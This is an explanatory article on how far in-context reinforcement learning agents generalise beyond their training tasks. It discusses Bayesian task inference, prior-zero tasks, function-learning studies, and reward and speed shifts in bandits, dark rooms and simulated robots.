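# How far in-context reinforcement learning generalises to obstacles unlike those in training

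## In-context reinforcement learning, and what makes an obstacle new

An agent does in-context reinforcement learning when it improves at a task by trial and error while its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, stay fixed. It receives a record of its observations, actions and rewards as input, and acts differently as the record grows. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent improves because an algorithm updates its weights after each batch of experience. Researchers have built agents that learn in context since 2016, mostly for small simulated worlds such as slot-machine problems, mazes and dark rooms with a hidden goal.

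How far in-context reinforcement learning generalises is unsettled. When an agent solves a problem that its training never contained, it may have worked out from its own failures how this problem differs from earlier ones. Or it may have recognised the problem as similar to one it had met many times before, and done what worked then. An observer who sees only the success cannot tell which happened, so interpreting the result requires knowing exactly what the training left out.

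### A dark room with a key

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in Dark Key-to-Door, a simulated room of 9×9 cells. One cell hides a key and another hides a door. The agent sees only its own coordinates, and at each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay put. It receives a reward of 1 when it first steps on the key and another 1 if it then reaches the door. Every other step earns no reward. The episode ends after 50 steps, and the agent starts again from a random cell while the key and door stay in the same places. The agent can do little but search in the first episode, but in later episodes a competent agent walks straight to the key and then to the door.

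Each placement of key and door is one task. The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics are the rules for how the agent's actions change the state of the environment, given as the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s, a) gives the payoff. In the dark room, the state is the agent's position and whether it has found the key, and the dynamics are the ordinary rules of moving on a grid. Any two placements have the same states, actions and dynamics. They differ in where the rewards are, which the agent cannot see and has to discover by walking into them.

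An ordinary policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) define an in-context policy as π(a | s, C), where C is the context, meaning the interaction history and any other evidence the agent receives when it chooses an action. The policy's weights stay fixed, so anything the agent learns about the current task can affect its behaviour only through C.

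An agent that learns in context performs better as C fills with information about the task. An agent that does well from its first step has generalised without learning in context, so Laskin and colleagues chose rooms where the observation gives no clue to the goal. A cruder check is to remove past rewards from the agent's input. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* with an agent for two-armed bandits, problems in which each of two levers pays out with an unknown probability and the agent has to find the better one. When they removed only the past rewards, the agent played at chance.

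### Three ways to train one

The policy π(a | s, C) comes from meta-training, which is earlier training on many tasks that a designer draws from a task distribution (the set of training tasks and their probabilities). Some papers call this stage pretraining. There are three main ways to meta-train a policy.

The oldest approach is to run reinforcement learning across many tasks on a network with memory. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) sampled tasks one at a time and let the agent play several episodes of each. At each step, their recurrent network received the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. Its memory carried over between episodes of the same task and was reset when the task changed. The training objective was the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so an agent that spent the first episode searching could make up the lost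 reward in the second, but how to search was left for it to learn. On bandits with five levers and 100 pulls, it collected an average reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, which is provably optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. Wang and colleagues published essentially the same method in the same month.

Laskin and colleagues took a different approach, called Algorithm Distillation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from its first unskilled attempts to competence. Then they trained a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) to predict each action in these histories from everything that came before it, by minimising −log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where h is the history so far and o the current observation. Because the source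 algorithm improves over the course of its history, the transformer has to output slightly better behaviour than its context contains to predict the next action well. When it runs on its own output in a new room, the improvement compounds. This works only if the context is long enough to show improvement; the near-optimal versions needed two to four episodes. The training histories also have to include the early, unskilled attempts. A control model trained only on expert play failed to explore in most of the rooms, presumably because an expert never has to search.

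*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which is trained without learning histories. The model receives a batch of interactions from a task and a query state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. The interactions can be collected by acting at random, as long as the best action for the query state is known during training. At test time, the model starts with an empty context and adds each finished episode to it. It samples actions from its predictions, so its uncertainty leads it to explore. The model was tested in a 10×10 room with one hidden goal, using 80 of the 100 possible goal cells for training and the other 20 for testing. Given random interactions with an average return of 1.1, it earned 61.5.

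These routes differ in how much of the adaptation the designers built in by hand. Moeini and colleagues discuss the criticism that these in-context learners were explicitly trained to behave as they do. They accept that it might apply to the two supervised routes but reject it for reinforcement learning, where the training signal rewards good actions without prescribing a method. Their distinction seems right, but in all three cases somebody chose the training tasks, and the agent only had to become good at adapting to those.

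### Why an unseen room can still be a familiar one

The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained an agent on fewer than 2,000 of them and found near-optimal performance on test tasks that were mostly unseen. They call this in-distribution generalisation, which a newcomer might think understates the result.

They use the term correctly. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) reserves "out-of-distribution" for tasks that do not come from the training distribution, and counts new draws from the same distribution as plain generalisation. On this definition, the rule that generated the tasks matters much more than the particular tasks that were drawn. The support of a distribution is the set of all tasks to which it gives a probability above zero (or a density above zero, where tasks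 vary continuously, as with a goal that can lie at any point of a pool). All 6,561 placements lie in the support, although about 4,500 of them were left out of the training set by chance.

If the training tasks came from a uniform draw of about 2,000, each cell held the key in roughly 25 of them and the door in roughly 25. The agent had therefore already dealt with every key cell and every door cell, and only the pairing was new. Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, and the results fit this picture. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on the test rooms. Even with 18 tasks, at least 63 of the 81 cells can never have held a key. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes but did not perform well. The best models were trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of the total.

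This kind of success is best described as interpolation, which means handling a new case by combining responses learned for the training cases around it. The held-out goals of Lee and colleagues are an even clearer example, because they trained on four-fifths of the cells, so nearly every test goal is next to a training goal.

Moeini and colleagues report a stronger deflationary hypothesis about early RL²-type agents, which is that the network identifies the training tasks most similar to the present one and then acts as if it were in one of them. This is a crude form of task inference, in which an agent works out from the context which known task it faces and acts as that task requires. The crudest version of the hypothesis would struggle to explain success on Dark Key-to-Door, because an agent that looked up the single closest training room would often walk to a cell beside the door and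 collect no reward. An agent that looked up the key and the door separately would do fine. The agent therefore learns two locations in the room that its weights could not have contained, but only the locations are new, since it has practised finding a key and a door thousands of times.

### A ladder of novelty

Harder tests change the form of the obstacle. The same room can be altered in six ways, ordered roughly from least to most unfamiliar to an agent trained in the original.

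| Change | In the dark room | Relation to the support |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen goal cell | A placement of key and door that never came up in training | Inside |
| Frequency shift | Training puts the key on the left side 95% of the time; the test puts it on the right 95% of the time | Inside |
| Parameter beyond its trained range | The room grows to 17×17 | Outside, with the old rules |
| Scrambled controls | The action "up" now moves the agent left | Outside, unless training scrambled the controls too |
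| Blocked route | A wall appears across the path to the door | Outside, unless training rooms had such walls |
| New rule | A block fills the only gap in a wall, and the agent has to push it | Outside |

A frequency shift is a test in which tasks rare in meta-training become common, though all lie within the support. It can hurt badly, because the agent's habits suit the old frequencies. There is nonetheless a limit on the damage, at least on paper. Lee and colleagues prove that if no task is more than C times as likely in the test as it was in training, the agent's expected regret (its shortfall in reward against the best possible policy) is at most C times the bound that holds on the training distribution. The step is short. Regret is never negative, so

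∑ P_test(τ) · Regret(τ) ≤ C · ∑ P_train(τ) · Regret(τ),

where τ runs over tasks. In the table's example a room with the key on the right goes from a 5% share to a 95% share, so C is 19. The full bound, with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and K episodes, grows as C·H^{3/2}·S·√(AK), up to logarithmic factors. It rests on a Bayesian account of what the trained model computes, and it assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, which no network trained on a sample of tasks will quite do.

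For a task outside the support, P_train is zero and no finite C exists, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The agent may still succeed, as Duan and colleagues' agent mostly did. They trained it on 5×5 mazes, with two episodes per maze, and tested it on 9×9 mazes where the corridors, walls and target worked the same way. In the large mazes it still reached the target in about 97% of first episodes, and its average path shortened from 180 steps to 152 in the second, so it was still using what it had found. But it did so less reliably. The second path was as short as the first or shorter in 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. These figures are for the best of several training runs.

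Distance from the support also differs from difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained one agent on pairs of levers that paid out with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and tested it on pairs with 0.1 and 0.9. The test pair lies outside the support but is easier, because the better lever can be identified sooner. The same pair lies inside the support for another agent, which they trained on the full range from 0 to 1.

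The same caution applies to scrambled controls. For an agent trained only with controls where "up" means up, a scrambled keypad is about as unfamiliar as anything in the table. Lee and colleagues, however, trained a model on rooms with many different scramblings of the five actions, then tested it on 20 held-out scramblings. That test is much closer to one with an unseen goal cell, because the model had practised working out the controls during training. Placing a test on the ladder therefore requires knowing the training tasks as well as the test itself.

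The blocked route and the pushable block change the kind of obstacle the agent faces. Both can be cases of structural novelty, in which the rules, objects or required actions of a test task lie outside the training support. A wall across a known path requires no new action, because the agent can go round it with the steps it has always used, but the agent must stop relying on a part of its context that was accurate until a moment ago. The pushable block requires more, because the agent was never rewarded for pushing anything in training. The agent would have to bump into the block, notice that it moved, infer that this is how the room works, and use that knowledge to reach a door it may not have found yet.

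Papers use "out of distribution" for several different rungs of this ladder. Lee and colleagues describe their model as generalising beyond its pretraining distribution and list unseen goals among the things it handles, though Laskin and colleagues call that kind of test in-distribution. Laskin and colleagues use "out of distribution" for a frequency shift, in which the bandit levers that rarely gave rewards in training become the ones that usually do. Lee and colleagues also use it for bandits whose rewards are more or less noisy than the single noise level in training. Moeini and colleagues apply the same label to the frequency-shifted bandit and to results from XLand 2.0, a large procedurally generated 3D world with varied goals and rules. Each use is defensible, but a reader can learn very little from the label alone about what an agent did.

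The upper rungs are the most interesting because of equifinality, which means reaching the same end by different means when circumstances change. A commuter whose train is cancelled, for example, can still get to work by bus, by bicycle or in a colleague's car. The matching test for an agent is a novel obstacle, a change that blocks its learned route to an end and whose solution was not needed in meta-training. If training already required the substitute route, the agent's success may show only that it has learned two routes and can tell which one to use. Success begins to count as evidence that the agent's behaviour is organised around the end, rather than around a stock of routes, only when the substitute route is new.

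## How the training tasks limit what an agent can infer

Meta-training limits what an agent can learn from its context because its objective pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest average return over the training task distribution. Tasks that never occur in that distribution don't affect the average.

### How averaging over tasks produces Bayesian inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. In each round of meta-training a task τ comes up with probability P(τ), the agent acts in it, and training adjusts the weights to raise

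J(π) = ∑ P(τ) · E[return of π in task τ].

The agent never observes τ. All it has is its history h. Now take all the training episodes that open with the same history. Some come from one task and some from another, and the share that comes from task τ is

P(τ | h) ∝ P(τ) · P(h | τ).

When different training tasks produce the same history h, the agent receives identical input and has to respond in the same way. The response that earns the most reward on average depends on how often each task τ occurs among the episodes with that history. Bayes' rule gives this proportion, called the posterior, as P(τ | h) ∝ P(h | τ)P(τ). The prior P(τ) is how often the task occurs in training, and the likelihood P(h | τ) is the probability that the task would produce those observations and rewards in reply to the agent's actions. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because the training episodes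 with a given history already contain the tasks in these proportions.

When an agent is uncertain which task it faces, the Bayes-optimal policy maximises its expected return. This policy explores only as far as exploring can raise later reward. Ortega and colleagues describe it as tailored to the given task distribution, so an agent that is optimal for one distribution may perform poorly on another.

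Ortega and colleagues' simplest example is a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. After t tosses with n heads, the best estimate of the chance of another head is (n + 1)/(t + 2), so three heads in four tosses give 4/6. A predictor needs to remember only the two counts. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, and its memory states formed almost the same lattice as the counts.

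Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory more widely. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the exact Bayesian answer, and trained ten recurrent networks on each, in episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and on the bandits they earned practically the same reward as the exact agent. The team also learned a mapping from each network's memory states to those of the exact agent. The exact agent's outputs from the mapped states closely matched the network's. The reverse mapping was less accurate, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction, so the exact agent represents both with one state, but a network may use two.

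The match in behaviour is more convincing than the match in internal states. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the exact agent's, presumably because a large random network ends up in a different state after each history.

The theory depends on the network being able to represent the optimal strategy and on training converging on it, conditions that *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the memory with a short window of recent steps, performance dropped dramatically. They took every test task from the training distribution, and went beyond training only by running some episodes for 30 steps. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of what agents compute on tasks from the training distribution, but leaves open what they compute on other tasks.

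### What happens to a task with prior zero

A task outside the support has P(τ) = 0. Multiplying zero by a likelihood gives zero, so the posterior stays at zero whatever the history contains. The remaining tasks still have to share a total probability of 1. For any two of them,

P(τ₁ | h) / P(τ₂ | h) = P(τ₁) / P(τ₂) × P(h | τ₁) / P(h | τ₂).

The ratio of two tasks' prior probabilities stays fixed, while each step multiplies their likelihood ratio by a new factor. Over a long history, the agent's belief therefore settles on the candidate task that predicts the observations best, even if it predicts them badly. When the true task is not among the candidates, this is the wrong task closest to it, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average gap between the log probabilities that the true task and the candidate assign to the observations). The agent can become very confident in this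 wrong task, because the ratio compares the candidates only with each other.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. The standard meta-training objective does not reward agents for responding to their own lack of knowledge, but the paper proposes changes to meta-training that make them do so.

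This argument requires every history to be possible in at least one training task. That holds for levers that give rewards at random, since any of them can produce any run of wins and losses, but it fails in a room where moves always work. Suppose an agent in the middle of the dark room tries to step right and stays where it was, because of a wall that no training room contained. Every training task gives that event a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule returns zero divided by zero. The network was never trained on such an input, so its next action depends on how its weights happen to extend beyond the data. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of any combination of input and memory state that never occurred in training. The theory, which predicts a particular mistake in noisy tasks, therefore makes no prediction when the agent meets an event that was impossible in every training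 task.

### A rare task and an absent one

Two small bandits show how much depends on whether the prior is low or zero.

In the first bandit, either the odd-numbered arms are good and the even ones bad, or the reverse. A good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a bad arm with probability 0.25. The odd arms were good in 95% of training bandits, so the prior odds are 19:1 in their favour. Suppose the agent now meets a bandit whose even arms are good, and it pulls an odd arm and gets no reward. A bad arm fails three times as often as a good one, so each failure divides the odds by 3, to 19:3, then 19:9, then 19:27. After three failures, the probability that the odd arms are good is 19/46, or 41%, and an even arm is the better choice.

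Bad arms sometimes give a reward, and each reward multiplies the odds by 3 again, so the switch takes six pulls on average. Including the times it switches back, the agent makes about seven wrong pulls in a long run, compared with two for an agent that starts undecided. If the test reverses the training frequencies, the average number of wrong pulls per bandit rises from 0.46 to 6.7. This is an increase by a factor of nearly 15, not far below the ceiling of 19 in Lee and colleagues' theorem, but the number of wrong pulls is still small. The delay grows with the logarithm of the prior odds. At 361:1, the square of 19:1, the agent would need six more failures than successes instead of three.

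The other bandit has two arms, and exactly one of them pays at each step. The paying arm swaps every time, so a player who alternates in time with it earns 1 per pull. Suppose the agent trained only on arms with fixed payout probabilities, of every value between 0 and 1. The step number is irrelevant in all those bandits, so the agent has no reason to let its choice depend on it. If it pulls the left arm with probability q at every step, it averages q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 per pull, and each arm pays on about half its pulls. The closest training task is a pair of arms that both pay with probability 0.5, so more pulls only make the agent more confident that neither arm is the better choice.

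A learner that reacts to its latest result can do even worse. Staying after a win and switching after a loss is reasonable with fixed arms, but here it earns at most one reward, because the reward moves away from each arm just as the learner switches to it. Switching after a win and staying after a loss would miss at most once. This solution is very simple and uses only actions available to the agent.

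The evidence for the alternating rule is also strong. The rule predicts every result with certainty, while the 50–50 pair gives each result a probability of one half, so n pulls favour the rule by 2ⁿ to 1. Had the rule started with a prior of one in a million, twenty pulls would have brought it level. With a prior of zero, no number of pulls will do. (In practice, a network trained on a few thousand bandits would probably never meet a task with a one-in-a-million share. A task can lie in the support on paper and still be absent from training.)

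Memory may add to the problem. With fixed arms, an agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm and can forget their order, but in the alternating bandit the order is essential. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks store more than the necessary counts, so some information about the order might survive, but nothing in training would have taught the rest of the network to use it.

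### Wrong inference, and a policy that cannot use the right one

Most in-context learners use one network both to interpret evidence and to choose actions. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) separates the two. An encoder turns the agent's history into a belief, which is a mean and a variance for each of a few hidden variables that describe the task. A policy then picks an action based on the current state and that belief. During training, a decoder must predict past and future states and rewards from the hidden variables, so the belief has to carry information about the task. On a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, the decoder learned to predict no reward in cells the agent had already visited, and the agent's return closely matched that of the Bayes-optimal policy.

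Zintgraf and colleagues expected two problems if the test tasks came from a different distribution than the training tasks. The inference would be wrong because the prior or the update would no longer fit, and the policy would "not be able to interpret a changed posterior" even if the encoder produced one.

Their grid can illustrate both failures, though they did not run this test. In training, the goal was never in the cells around the start. If a tester put it there, the agent would have no reason to search those cells, which is a failure of inference. If the agent stepped on the goal by chance on its way out, the encoder might represent the unexpected reward as a belief unlike any in training. The policy has never acted on such a belief, so the agent might still fail to return to the goal. Its wandering would look the same in both cases, although only in the second would it have picked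 up the information it needed.

The paper suggests that the decoder's prediction errors could show when the agent is out of distribution and may need more training, which implies that the context alone may not be enough.

Moeini and colleagues report the nearest-task hypothesis as a possible explanation for the limited reach of early agents. A Bayesian agent behaves as this hypothesis describes once a single training task holds nearly all the posterior probability. While it is still uncertain, a full Bayesian agent is more capable than a nearest-task matcher, because it can weigh several tasks at once and choose an action that helps to tell them apart. But both need some training task to be a good guide to the new one. Early benchmarks often required little more than identifying the task. In two of VariBAD's four simulated-robot tests, the only tasks were running forwards and running backwards,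 so an agent that could tell which one it faced had all the information it needed.

### Evidence from learning functions

Supervised in-context learning is a cleaner test because it involves no exploration. A network receives input-output pairs from an unknown function and has to predict the output for a new input. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning a new task from the context and recovering one from training. When the tasks are functions, it is fairly easy to tell which has happened.

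In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Wang and colleagues of the 2016 bandit agents) trained three copies of GPT-2, a small transformer, from scratch. They trained one only on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on quadratic functions, and one on small neural networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through). Each copy reached near-zero error on new functions of its own type. On the other types, its error approached that of the best function of its own type, fitted by gradient descent to the same examples. For example, the copy trained on linear functions still fitted linear functions to quadratic data.

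The error of ordinary linear regression is known to spike when the number of examples equals the number of inputs. The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions showed the same spike, at exactly 20 examples, when they were given an unfamiliar type of function. This strongly supports the interpretation above, because simple confusion would not explain a failure at that particular point.

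Wang and colleagues then trained a model on all three types together and tested it on square roots, cubics, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a different type of unit. It did about as well as the best single-type model, which was the ReLU one each time. They also prove that, for a mixture of linear tasks, the context shifts the predictor's weights towards the training component with the lower error and towards the one whose inputs resemble the test inputs. The proof applies to an ideal predictor, not a trained network. Still, it is close to the idea that belief settles on the nearest wrong task, and it raises the concern that superficial similarity between inputs can help determine which task is nearest.

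More varied training helped only with the aspect of the task that was varied. In one experiment, the network had to compute a score for each input and output an arbitrary label attached to that score, with the labels changing from one sequence to the next. Only the model trained on the widest range of labels could handle labels far outside that range. When researchers replaced the linear score with a quadratic one, training on more labels made no difference, even though the right label appeared in the context. Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, showed the same limit. Given ten labels that depended on a random linear function of word embeddings, it scored close to the 10% expected from random guessing. A GPT-2 trained on this task learned it well, so the task was not too hard for transformers in general.

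Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, identified a case in which a model provably succeeds on tasks outside the support of its training distribution. Each task is a linear function y = w·x plus noise, defined by the vector w. In the simplest version, every training function is a multiple of either x₁ or x₂, so the mixture x₁ + x₂ lies outside that support. A transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention (a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine parts of their input) nonetheless predicts this function correctly once it has enough examples.

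The general theorem covers training on several separate subspaces of task vectors. The model's error on any task in their span, meaning anything one can build by adding vectors from them, comes as close as one likes to the noise level σ². If training covers only one subspace, of dimension r, the error on tasks tilted away from it by an angle θ tends to

r · sin²θ + σ²,

however many examples the context contains. The reason is that the trained model takes one step of gradient descent and projects the result onto the span of the training tasks. The function x₁ + x₂ lies in the span and survives the projection. The function x₃ does not, so the projection deletes it.

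This result does not fit the strict Bayesian account. An exact Bayesian predictor for the same training tasks would give mixtures a prior of zero, so given noisy data from x₁ + x₂, it would converge on one direction and drop the other. The linear-attention model generalises better because it fails the condition that the network can represent the optimal strategy. It is too simple to identify which family a function comes from, so the best it can do is keep both directions.

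Larger models can behave in the same way. Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2 on three cosine curves, one at a time, and it predicted mixtures of the three with negligible error. When it was trained on only one curve, it did worse the further the test curve was from that one. Yet Wang and colleagues' mixed model, whose training included linear and quadratic functions, did no better on their sum than a model trained only on ReLU networks. Their set-up has more inputs and a third, more flexible type of function, and either could explain the different result. It is still hard to predict whether a transformer will blend the tasks it was trained on or use only one.

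### The case for a general learning rule

The rival account is that a meta-trained network may acquire an update rule that works far beyond its training tasks. Moeini and colleagues describe the hypothesis that the forward pass (the computation that turns the input into an action) carries out a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Temporal-difference learning is a good example of what such an algorithm might be. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state, and after moving from s to s′ with reward r it makes the update

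V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. Nothing in this formula refers to keys, doors or any particular room. A network that computed it from its context could evaluate states in a room with walls as well as in one without.

Moeini and colleagues survey proofs that a transformer with the right weights can carry out temporal-difference learning exactly, and that transformers can approximate several standard exploration algorithms. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. For temporal-difference learning, there is also evidence that the right weights emerge when a simplified transformer is trained to estimate values on many tasks. That evidence concerns estimating how good a policy is, which is easier than finding a better one.

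The argument is strongest for Algorithm Distillation, the method in which a transformer imitates the learning histories of another algorithm. Ortega and colleagues' derivation implies that the best possible imitator gives action a the probability

∑ P(τ | h) · P(a | τ, h).

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict the best action in task τ, so P(a | τ, h) depends on the task and the prior over tasks matters. In Algorithm Distillation, the label comes from a source algorithm that is not given the task. Its action depends only on its own history, so P(a | τ, h) is the same for every τ that could have produced h. Because the posterior over tasks sums to 1, averaging over it leaves this probability unchanged, and the prior drops out. A perfect imitator would therefore act just as the source algorithm does and generalise only as far.

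Real imitators fall short of a perfect copy of the source algorithm in two ways. Their context usually holds a few episodes rather than the whole history, so the network has to infer what the algorithm had learned earlier, and the training tasks can influence that inference. The network is also trained to match the algorithm only on histories from the training tasks, so two networks that agree on all of those histories can still behave completely differently on a new task, such as a room with a wall.

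The large number of training tasks also supports the hypothesis, but is weak evidence by itself. A network with limited capacity cannot store a separate solution for each of a million tasks, and a rule that works for all of them takes less room. But such a rule can be narrow. In Dark Key-to-Door, "a key in some cell and a door in some cell" would cover every unseen room, but is far from a general algorithm. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) makes the related point that many similar training tasks can push a model towards a specialised solution that works only on new tasks from the same distribution.

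### What each mechanism predicts

The two accounts make different predictions about how an agent's performance changes over repeated trials.

| Test | If the agent infers a known task | If the agent has a general learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that were rare in training become common | Recovers, after a delay that grows with the logarithm of the prior odds | Recovers about as fast as it learns a training task |
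| Rewards follow a pattern absent from training | Settles on the closest known pattern, more firmly with each trial | Fails too, if the rule assumes fixed rewards |
| Controls are scrambled for the first time | No reliable improvement | Learns the new controls by trial and error |
| A route closes after many successes | Takes longer to give up the route, the more often it worked | Gives it up after a limited number of failures |
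| The task is of a new kind | Improves early, then levels off below the best return | Starts slowly and keeps improving |

The frequency shift is the weakest test of whether an agent can go beyond its training support, because both mechanisms recover from it. The length of the delay before recovery can still distinguish training methods, as it does in a comparison of Algorithm Distillation with RL² on bandits. The alternating arms also separate the mechanisms poorly, because a general rule works only on problems that fit its assumptions. Most textbook bandit algorithms assume fixed payout probabilities, so they would fail along with the task-inferring agent.

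An agent that infers which task it is in and one that learns by temporal differences should respond differently when a familiar route closes. VariBAD models the task as fixed while the agent is in it, so old and new evidence count equally. If each success multiplies the odds that a route works by 3 and each failure divides them by 3, then 50 successes take 50 failures to cancel. A temporal-difference rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would roughly halve its estimate after seven failures in a row, whether 5 or 500 successes had come before. Training on tasks that change partway through would remove much of this difference, because the agent's prior would then give some probability to the route closing.

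A Bayesian agent with a broad enough prior would look very much like an agent with a general rule. Ortega and colleagues give an extreme example, a prior over every computer program, in which a program of L bits has probability 2^(−L). This prior gives some probability to almost every regularity, including the alternating arms. Each pull favours the right rule over a coin flip by a factor of 2, so a rule that takes 30 bits to write down would need about 30 pulls to become as probable as the coin flip.

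## When the reward changes

When only the reward changes, everything the agent has learned about moving around still applies. It has to find and take the actions that are now rewarded, and its past rewards give it direct evidence of the change. A changed reward should therefore be one of the easier changes for an in-context learner to adapt to, and for some agents it is.

### Odd arms and even arms

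Laskin and colleagues tested Algorithm Distillation on a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test.

The training histories came from Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm. UCB scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often it has pulled that arm, and then pulls the arm with the highest score. Laskin and colleagues rescaled each agent's reward r as

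(r − r_random) / (r_UCB − r_random),

so random play scores 0 and UCB scores 1.

Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned reliably on bandits drawn with the same frequencies as in training. When the frequencies were flipped, Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, and RL² did worse. A third agent, which imitated only expert play, did poorly in both cases.

The training objectives explain most of this. An accurate imitator copies its source algorithm whatever the training frequencies were, and UCB does not use arm numbers. RL² is trained to maximise total reward, so training rewards it for favouring odd arms. If one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.25, the six-pull delay calculated earlier applies to each of the five odd arms and takes about 30 of the 100 pulls.

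That uses up many pulls, but it leaves 70 in which to recover. Laskin and colleagues write in one passage that RL² cannot learn the shifted bandits, although elsewhere they claim only that Algorithm Distillation generalises better. If RL² did fail outright, a sensible prior would not fully explain it. The network may have had too little practice with the rare bandits to handle a long run of failures on odd arms. The type of network is a less likely cause, since giving RL² a transformer generally brought no advantage over its original recurrent network.

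The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a lopsided set of tasks without acquiring its bias, provided that the algorithm it imitates has no such bias. Moeini and colleagues' survey presents this as remarkable out-of-distribution generalisation, which is too generous for a frequency shift, because the behaviour that solves the test (try all the arms, then stay with the best) also solves every training bandit.

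### Noisier rewards

Lee and colleagues changed the rewards between training and testing. They trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer on five-armed bandits. Each arm's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then tested the model on 200 bandits at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and measured its total regret after 500 pulls. The model matched UCB and Thompson sampling, another classical algorithm, at the training noise level, and they report that this performance was robust to the other two. They also report success with rewards that were always either 0 or 1.

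Raising the noise from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the problem harder for any learner, because the number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart grows with the square of the noise. That number rises by a factor of (0.5/0.3)², or about 2.8. A model that still weights rewards as if the noise were 0.3 will give each one too much weight and may settle on an arm too early.

But the error is mostly harmless, because the training bandit closest to the noisy one has exactly the same average rewards, so an agent that mistakes one for the other still settles on the best arm. The same is true of rewards of 0 and 1, for the same reason. These tests lie outside the training support, but treating the new task as an old one still gives the right answer, unlike in the alternating bandit.

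### Running faster than in training

Simulated running robots allow a cleaner test, because the designer can withhold a whole range of targets from training. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two such robots. A two-legged "cheetah" must run at a hidden target speed between 0.1 and 3.0, and loses reward in proportion to how far its speed is from the target. A four-legged "ant" must run in a hidden direction between 0 and 360 degrees.

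Their agent, S-ICQL, first learns a model that predicts the next reward and state from recent experience. The model's summary of that experience becomes the context for a transformer with three outputs: a policy, the value V(s) of a state, and the value Q(s, a) of an action in that state. Training then gives each action in the data a weight of

exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ],

where a smaller λ makes the weighting more selective. The policy therefore copies good actions more than bad ones, even when the data come from mediocre agents.

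Liu and colleagues tested out-of-distribution generalisation by training on the lower speeds or directions and testing on the remaining, higher ones. Higher scores are better throughout. For the cheetah, a score closer to zero means a smaller error in speed.

| Agent | Cheetah, same range as training | Cheetah, higher speeds | Ant, same range as training | Ant, held-out directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
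| S-ICQL | −35.5 | −83.5 | 813 | 665 |
| Best of seven rivals | −55.3 | −101.9 | 745 | 580 |
| Algorithm Distillation | −67.4 | −112.5 | 215 | 159 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | −78.4 | −137.3 | 591 | 205 |

S-ICQL beat all seven rivals on both shifted tests, but it did not solve either. Its loss on the cheetah more than doubled, and its score of −83.5 was worse than any of the eight methods had at familiar speeds. Over an episode of 200 steps, that is an average error of about 0.42 per step, compared with 0.18 at familiar speeds. Part of the increase may be unavoidable, because a faster target takes longer to reach from a standstill. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer lost about two-thirds of its score on the ant. The comparison puts that method at a disadvantage, because it relies on having the best action in its training data, and Liu and colleagues used data of mixed quality.

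It is also unclear how much extrapolation these scores require. Suppose an agent simply ran at the highest speed from its training. If the shifted test used the main experiments' split of 45 training tasks and 5 test tasks, the held-out speeds would cover roughly the top tenth of the range. The agent would then lose only about 29 points per episode, plus whatever it lost while accelerating. If half the range were held out, it would lose about 145 points, and a score of −83.5 would mean that S-ICQL had gone well beyond its trained speeds.

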